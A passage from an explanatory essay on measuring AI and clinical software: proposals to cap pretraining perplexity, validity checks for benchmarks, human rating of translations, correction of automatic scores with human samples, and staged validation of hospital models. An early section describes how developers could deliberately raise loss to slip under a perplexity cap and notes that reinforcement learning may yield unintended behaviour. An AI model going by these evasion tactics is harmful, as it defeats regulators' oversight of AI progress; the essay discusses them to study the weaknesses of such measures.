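Perplexity has held up well under that pressure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and published Anthropic's loss figures in reply. Although a high loss is easy to fake, just as a student can fail an exam on purpose, a low loss on fresh text is hard to fake because the model has to predict words it has never seen in that order.

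Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any test text that contains a Z, though it could be extremely capable. A developer could also raise perplexity less obviously. Suppose one token in 100 is a symbol that users seldom need, and training cuts the probability the model assigns to it where it appears from one in ten to one in ten billion. The loss rises by about 0.21, which raises a perplexity of 8 to 9.8 without reducing the model's ability elsewhere. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, Kaplan thinks developers could avoid the limit in this general way with almost no downside.

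Private or refreshed text would not stop them, since the model predicts the symbol badly wherever it occurs. Larsen and colleagues propose auditors who read the training code and data, and who train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability comes back. They expect auditors to catch blatant cases, but point out that it may be unclear what counts as cheating, since a company might have good reasons to change its training objective or how it divides text into tokens.

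Splitting text into tokens differently changes the loss per token, even when nobody means to cheat. If two models assign the same total probability to a page, with a summed loss of 500, the one that splits it into 250 tokens has a loss of 2.0 per token and the one that splits it into 200 has 2.5. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists this among the obstacles to comparing companies, along with differences in training data. Adjusting for token length, as Ivanov did, is a simple remedy for the token problem.

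A cap on perplexity would have a more basic fault even if every developer were honest, because perplexity describes a model before the second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so the cap would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

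Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Across the 19 open models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, perplexity and release date together accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. On that evidence, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, with a plausible range for the remaining speed of about a third to three quarters of the present speed. Ivanov doubts that the figure necessarily applies to the leading companies' models, and a cap would give those companies a reason to put more effort into the stages it doesn't cover.

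Kaplan thinks that shift would be dangerous, because reinforcement learning may be more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the cap would fit Campbell's claim about distorted processes, since developers could obey it and still make AI development less safe. A limit can also become a target. Manheim cites a rule on the maximum hours airline crews may work, which led airlines to schedule crews as close to the maximum as they could.

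Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These cover more of what matters, but a developer facing a cap could try to do badly on them too. Pachocki also asked for other measurements and named the omission of later training as a difficulty, so the two disagree more about how far to rely on perplexity than about whether several measures are needed.

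Larsen and colleagues still favour the cap because they think slower progress is worthwhile and developers could amend the standard as its faults emerged. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and that a leak or a relaxed limit would then release several months' progress at once. They would prefer to restrict those discoveries too. They also want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, and Pachocki's proposal does not name one.

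## Checking the measure against human judgement and real outcomes

A score that is hard to fake, such as low perplexity, can still measure the wrong thing. To check whether it does, evaluators have to compare it with something closer to the quality it is meant to measure, such as a skilled reader's judgement or patient outcomes.

### From a score to a claim

Concluding that a model can reason because it solved 90 per cent of a set of school arithmetic problems requires an argument linking the test result to the ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps of this argument for GSM8K, a test of primary-school arithmetic. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. The argument can fail at any step. A model may reason well but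 make an arithmetic mistake, or lose the mark because it wrote the answer in the wrong format.

The choice of questions also limits what a score can predict. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on old AIME papers therefore doesn't predict how well it would handle larger numbers.

Comparing several tests provides further evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two checks from psychology, using the many benchmarks for mathematical reasoning as its example. Scores on those benchmarks should agree with one another (*convergent validity*) and agree less with scores for other abilities (*discriminant validity*). A correlation of 0.9 between two mathematics tests across 30 models would be encouraging, but if both tests correlated just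 as strongly with a test of French vocabulary, they may only be measuring how large the models are. Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, set out both checks in 1959 with the psychologist Donald Fiske.

The same comparison can reveal tuning. If some developers train on one mathematics benchmark, its scores will start to diverge from those on the others, but if they train on all of them, the scores may remain consistent, which would hide the tuning.

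Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they meant to test | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
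| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. These figures are based on what authors reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody argued that it was. The 53.4 per cent also includes arguments of very different strength. The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and most papers had only one main reviewer. On the 46 papers reviewed twice, reviewers' agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

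Evidence that a measure is valid can also go out of date, as it did for BLEURT once researchers trained systems to score well on it. Evaluators therefore have to keep collecting human judgements after the measure is in use.

### How people rate translations

The most detailed method in common use is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A professional translator marks each error, gives it a category such as mistranslation, and rates it minor or major. A formula then turns the marks into a score. If the formula deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error, a translation that drops the "not" from "The patient should not take aspirin" loses five points, while a correct but clumsy translation with two minor errors loses two.

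Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT used for most language pairs in 2025, drops MQM's error categories. Raters mark the errors and their severity, then give the translation a score from 0 to 100. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports that this was 32 per cent faster than MQM, produced better agreement, and didn't need raters trained in the categories. Calculating the score from the marked errors alone worked less well than also asking raters for a score.

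Even professional translators miss many errors when they assess translations. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) had translators, paid by Google, re-examine translations whose errors had already been marked using MQM. When translators reviewed their own work, they deleted about a tenth of the errors they had marked and added 30 per cent more for Chinese–English and 41 per cent more for English–German. Two translators working separately agreed on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal, only 53 to 58 per cent of the time. After both sets of marks had been reviewed, agreement rose to between 57 and 66 per cent.

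Riley and colleagues also planted false errors to see whether reviewers would remove them. On average, reviewers left in 13 per cent of them for Chinese–English and 25 per cent for English–German. A few reviewers accounted for much of this, including one who left in 79 per cent. An evaluator can catch such reviewers by planting a few false errors in their ordinary work.

In a cheaper variant, a program marks errors before the translator starts. This improved agreement with the reviewed ratings and took slightly less time than starting from nothing. The translators kept only about half of the program's marks unchanged and added far more of their own. But one of the programs was a version of GEMBA, which some developers now use as a reward. If a system has learned to avoid the errors GEMBA marks, raters who start from GEMBA's marks may rate it a little more leniently, which would make the human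 check somewhat less independent.

### Several translations at once

Raters can judge more consistently if they see competing translations side by side. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this with professional translators on English–Japanese, using nine systems and a human translation. The table gives the results for one to four translations on screen. Disagreement is the average gap, in points out of 100, between two scores for the same translation.

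| Translations shown | Seconds per segment | Disagreement between raters | Raters' disagreement with themselves | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Showing raters three translations at once worked best overall. Raters spent 31 per cent less time per segment than when they saw one at a time, and they disagreed less with each other. But they were no more consistent with themselves and marked fewer errors, so some of the time saved may come from less thorough marking. Zouhar and colleagues also found that a translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the screen. Choosing at random which translations appear together spreads this small penalty across the systems.

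Averaging removes much of the 17-point disagreement. If the disagreement were pure noise, a system's average over the 97 segments in this test would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. That is small enough to separate good systems from poor ones, but too large to settle the order of the leading systems, which are two points apart.

More ratings would help most where systems have similar results. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, propose that raters first assess every system on a few items. A program then repeatedly picks the next system to rate, giving each a probability proportional to 1/rank in the results so far. If four systems stayed in the same order, 400 further ratings would be split roughly 192, 96, 64 and 48, from first place to last. Every system keeps some chance of being picked, so one with unlucky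 early ratings can still recover.

In simulations based on 37 past WMT campaigns, this gave an average rank correlation of 0.951 with the full human results, against 0.924 when every system got equal effort. The correlation gave most weight to the top places. A more elaborate rule, which favours the system whose next rating would most reduce the risk of a wrong order, did about as well. Raters see better and better translations as the campaign goes on, and may become stricter without noticing. The simulations could not test for this because they reused old ratings. WMT adopted the approach for its 2026 competition.

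Errors in human ratings can also carry over into automatic metrics. WMT (2026) ranks metrics by how well they predict contrastive ESA scores from human raters. If the raters consistently overlook a fault, the metrics would also fail to penalise it, and training a system on those metrics would not correct it.

### Correcting a large automatic score with a small human sample

Rating everything by hand is rarely affordable, but a small human sample can correct a large automatic score. Suppose a metric gives a system an average of 80 on 10,000 segments. An evaluator also draws 200 segments at random and has people rate them. On those 200, the metric averages 81 and the people average 71, so the metric is 10 points too generous. The corrected estimate is

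80 + (71 − 81) = 70

The answer is 70 rather than 71 because the metric's scores suggest that the sample was slightly easier than the rest.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply this method, called *prediction-powered evaluation*, to differences between translation systems. They add a weight λ that sets how far to rely on the metric:

estimate = λ × (metric average on the unrated segments) + average of (human score − λ × metric score) on the sample

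Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, while λ = 0 leaves out the metric and gives the plain human average of 71. If the sample is random, the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, however biased the metric is. The best λ depends on how closely the metric follows human scores.

Now suppose the developer trains the system on the metric, and the metric's scores all rise by 10 points while the translations stay the same. The metric averages 90 on the large set and 91 on the sample, and people still give the sample an average of 71. The estimate is 90 + (71 − 91), which is again 70. The inflation raises both metric averages equally, and it cancels because the estimate adds one and subtracts the other. The correction has doubled from 10 points to 20, a sign that the metric has become less reliable for this system.

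This works only if people rate the new system's own output. An evaluator who reused the old correction of 10 points would report 80 and miss the problem.

Using a metric alongside human ratings modestly reduces the number of ratings needed. When unrated segments far outnumber rated ones, the share saved is about the square of the metric's correlation with human ratings, measured on the differences between two systems' scores, so a correlation of 0.35 saves about 12 per cent. Across six WMT data sets, Gao and colleagues found that the best metric in each would save between 9 and 19 per cent, and BLEU between 0.3 and 4 per cent. But relying on the metric alone is much riskier. With GEMBA alone, intervals that should have contained the true difference 95 per cent of the time did so only about 30 per cent of the time, while the corrected intervals came close to 95 per cent.

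A biased sample gives a biased correction. Suppose all 200 rated segments are news, which the metric scores 10 points too high, but half of the 10,000 segments are social media posts in a dialect, which it scores 50 points too high. The average error is then 30 points, so the corrected score should be 50, not 70. The evaluator should draw the sample at random from everything the claim covers, and only after the developer has submitted the system. Otherwise the developer could take extra care over the segments that people will rate.

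A small sample gives a noisy correction. If the gap between human and metric scores varies from segment to segment with a standard deviation of 20, the correction has a standard error of 1.4 points with 200 ratings and 4.5 with 20. A small sample can also miss rare but serious errors. If one translation in 100 is dangerously wrong, a sample of 20 has an 82 per cent chance of containing none, and a sample of 200 has a 13 per cent chance. Gao and colleagues found that the usual significance test can produce too many false positives in small samples, and that a test based on randomly flipping the signs of the differences was more reliable.

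### An order of checks for clinical AI

A bilingual reader can quickly judge a translation, but nobody can tell just by looking at a risk score whether it will help the patient. Hospitals can still run cheap checks first, which may rule out a bad model before anyone pays for a trial.

The cheapest check is an audit of the label. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a 2021 guide by Ziad Obermeyer and others, tells an organisation to list the algorithms it uses and make somebody responsible for the list. For each algorithm, staff write down the *ideal target* (what the decision should depend on) and the *actual target* (what the model predicts). For the care-management algorithm, these were health needs and cost. Staff then check whether patients from different groups with the same score also have the same level of the ideal target. If they don't, the organisation should either retrain the model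 on a better label or stop using the model.

An audit needs some measure of the ideal target, but the hospital's records may not contain one. For example, they don't show strokes that were never diagnosed. In such cases, the hospital would have to test a random sample of patients, whether or not a doctor had thought testing necessary. Like the 200 human ratings, the results would show how far off the proxy is.

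The next step is to validate the model at hospitals that had no part in building it, using the exact version on sale and an outcome definition fixed beforehand. The independent tests of Epic's original sepsis model show why the definition must be fixed first. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline, lists what researchers should disclose about a prediction model, including its data, its outcome and how they tested it. Following the guideline makes a poor label easier to spot but doesn't improve it.

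Past records are usually tidier than live ones. A silent run on current patients, with the scores hidden from staff, reveals practical faults, such as a blood test that reaches the software two hours after the score was due. It can't show whether staff would act on an alert, or whether doing so would help the patient.

Only a comparison of patients treated with and without a model can show whether it improves their outcomes, and random assignment is the best protection against other differences between the two groups. Randomising individual patients can fail if an alert for one patient changes how the doctor treats the next, so researchers often randomise whole wards or hospitals. DECIDE-AI, a guideline from 2022, covers the small early studies in which clinicians first use a system on real patients. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, covers randomised trials and asks researchers to name the software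 version and explain how people used its output. Without those details, a reader can't tell which product the result applies to.

The trial should measure an outcome that matters to patients, which requires a large sample. If 10 per cent of patients die under ordinary care, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 9 per cent. Randomising wards instead of patients raises the number further. The need for such large samples is one reason trials such as MASAI rely on surrogate outcomes.

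### Monitoring after deployment

A model that passed its trial can still perform worse later if the hospital's patients, equipment or record-keeping change. Accuracy figures are a poor way to detect this, because the model's alerts distort them.

Keeping a small comparison group avoids this. In the earlier example, alerts cut complications from 100 to 40 per 1,000 patients. If the hospital withheld alerts from a random tenth of 10,000 patients, about 10 per cent of that group would have complications, compared with 4 per cent of the rest. The benefit would be clear even though the model's measured accuracy had dropped. But about 60 people in the comparison group would have complications that alerts could have prevented, which is hard to defend once the benefit is known.

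When a new version arrives, the hospital can switch it on ward by ward in random order and compare it with the old one. No patient goes without alerts, and the hospital learns whether the update helped. Staff can also watch for early signs of trouble that don't depend on outcomes, such as missing inputs or a sudden rise in the number of alerts. These signs show that something has changed, but not whether patients are worse off.

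### Who checks and who pays

The developer can test a model at the lowest cost, but it also profits from a good result. Hospitals have more reason to want an accurate result, but few have the staff to run a validation, and hundreds using the same product would repeat much of the work. Campbell wanted outside evaluators. University of Michigan researchers filled that role for Epic's sepsis model, but their results came three years after its release, and no one had been required to produce them.

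An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Developers could instead pay into a shared fund, with a public body choosing the evaluator and everyone agreeing beforehand to publish the result. Developers would then pay for the test without controlling it. NICE's conditional approval of colonoscopy software only partly achieves this, because the companies have to collect the evidence themselves.

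Translation research has a milder version of the problem. WMT's organisers include employees of Cohere and Google, whose systems raters assessed in 2025. But WMT publishes its ratings, so outsiders can reanalyse them, as Gao and colleagues did. Most researchers skip human evaluation altogether. Zouhar and Kocmi (2026), in *Pearmut*, found none in 55 of 82 translation papers from major conferences in 2025. They blame the cost and the difficulty of setting up the software, and offer a free tool that five researchers got working in 11 minutes on average. Researchers who use it still have to find and pay raters who know both languages.

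### Are outcome trials too slow?

Developers replace language models every few months, but the MASAI trial began enrolling women in 2021 and its final results came out in 2026. By the time a trial's results are published, hospitals may no longer be able to buy the product that was tested. If every version needed its own trial, patients would wait years for better software or never get it.

Some outcomes, however, are known quickly, such as whether a patient survives sepsis, which is usually clear within a month. Recruitment then takes most of the time. A health system with 2,000 eligible patients a month would need over a year to enrol the 27,000 in the earlier calculation, but ten such systems together would need about six weeks. Recruiting from more systems doesn't help with cancer screening, where the delay comes from the disease.

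A trial can also continue through software updates. Researchers can keep one comparison group throughout and switch the other group to each new version as it comes out. The trial then tests a policy of using the latest software, which is closer to what a hospital buys. But the overall result may not reveal a bad version if the others are good, since each version is used for only some of the patients.

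For smaller updates, a developer can show that the new version does at least as well as the old one in a silent run. The US Food and Drug Administration allows something similar for medical devices. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can describe future changes and the tests they must pass, then make those changes without a new application each time. This again relies on a proxy, because it assumes that a more accurate version will be better for patients. The assumption is reasonable if the update corrects how the software reads one type of scanner, but much weaker if the developer trained the new version on the measure used to approve it.

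Hospitals can skip updates and keep a version of the software that has passed a trial until there is good evidence for its successor, though they risk missing a real improvement. How long they wait should depend on what the software does. A tool that drafts appointment letters doesn't need a mortality trial, but a hospital has much more reason to wait for one if the software decides which patients a doctor sees first.
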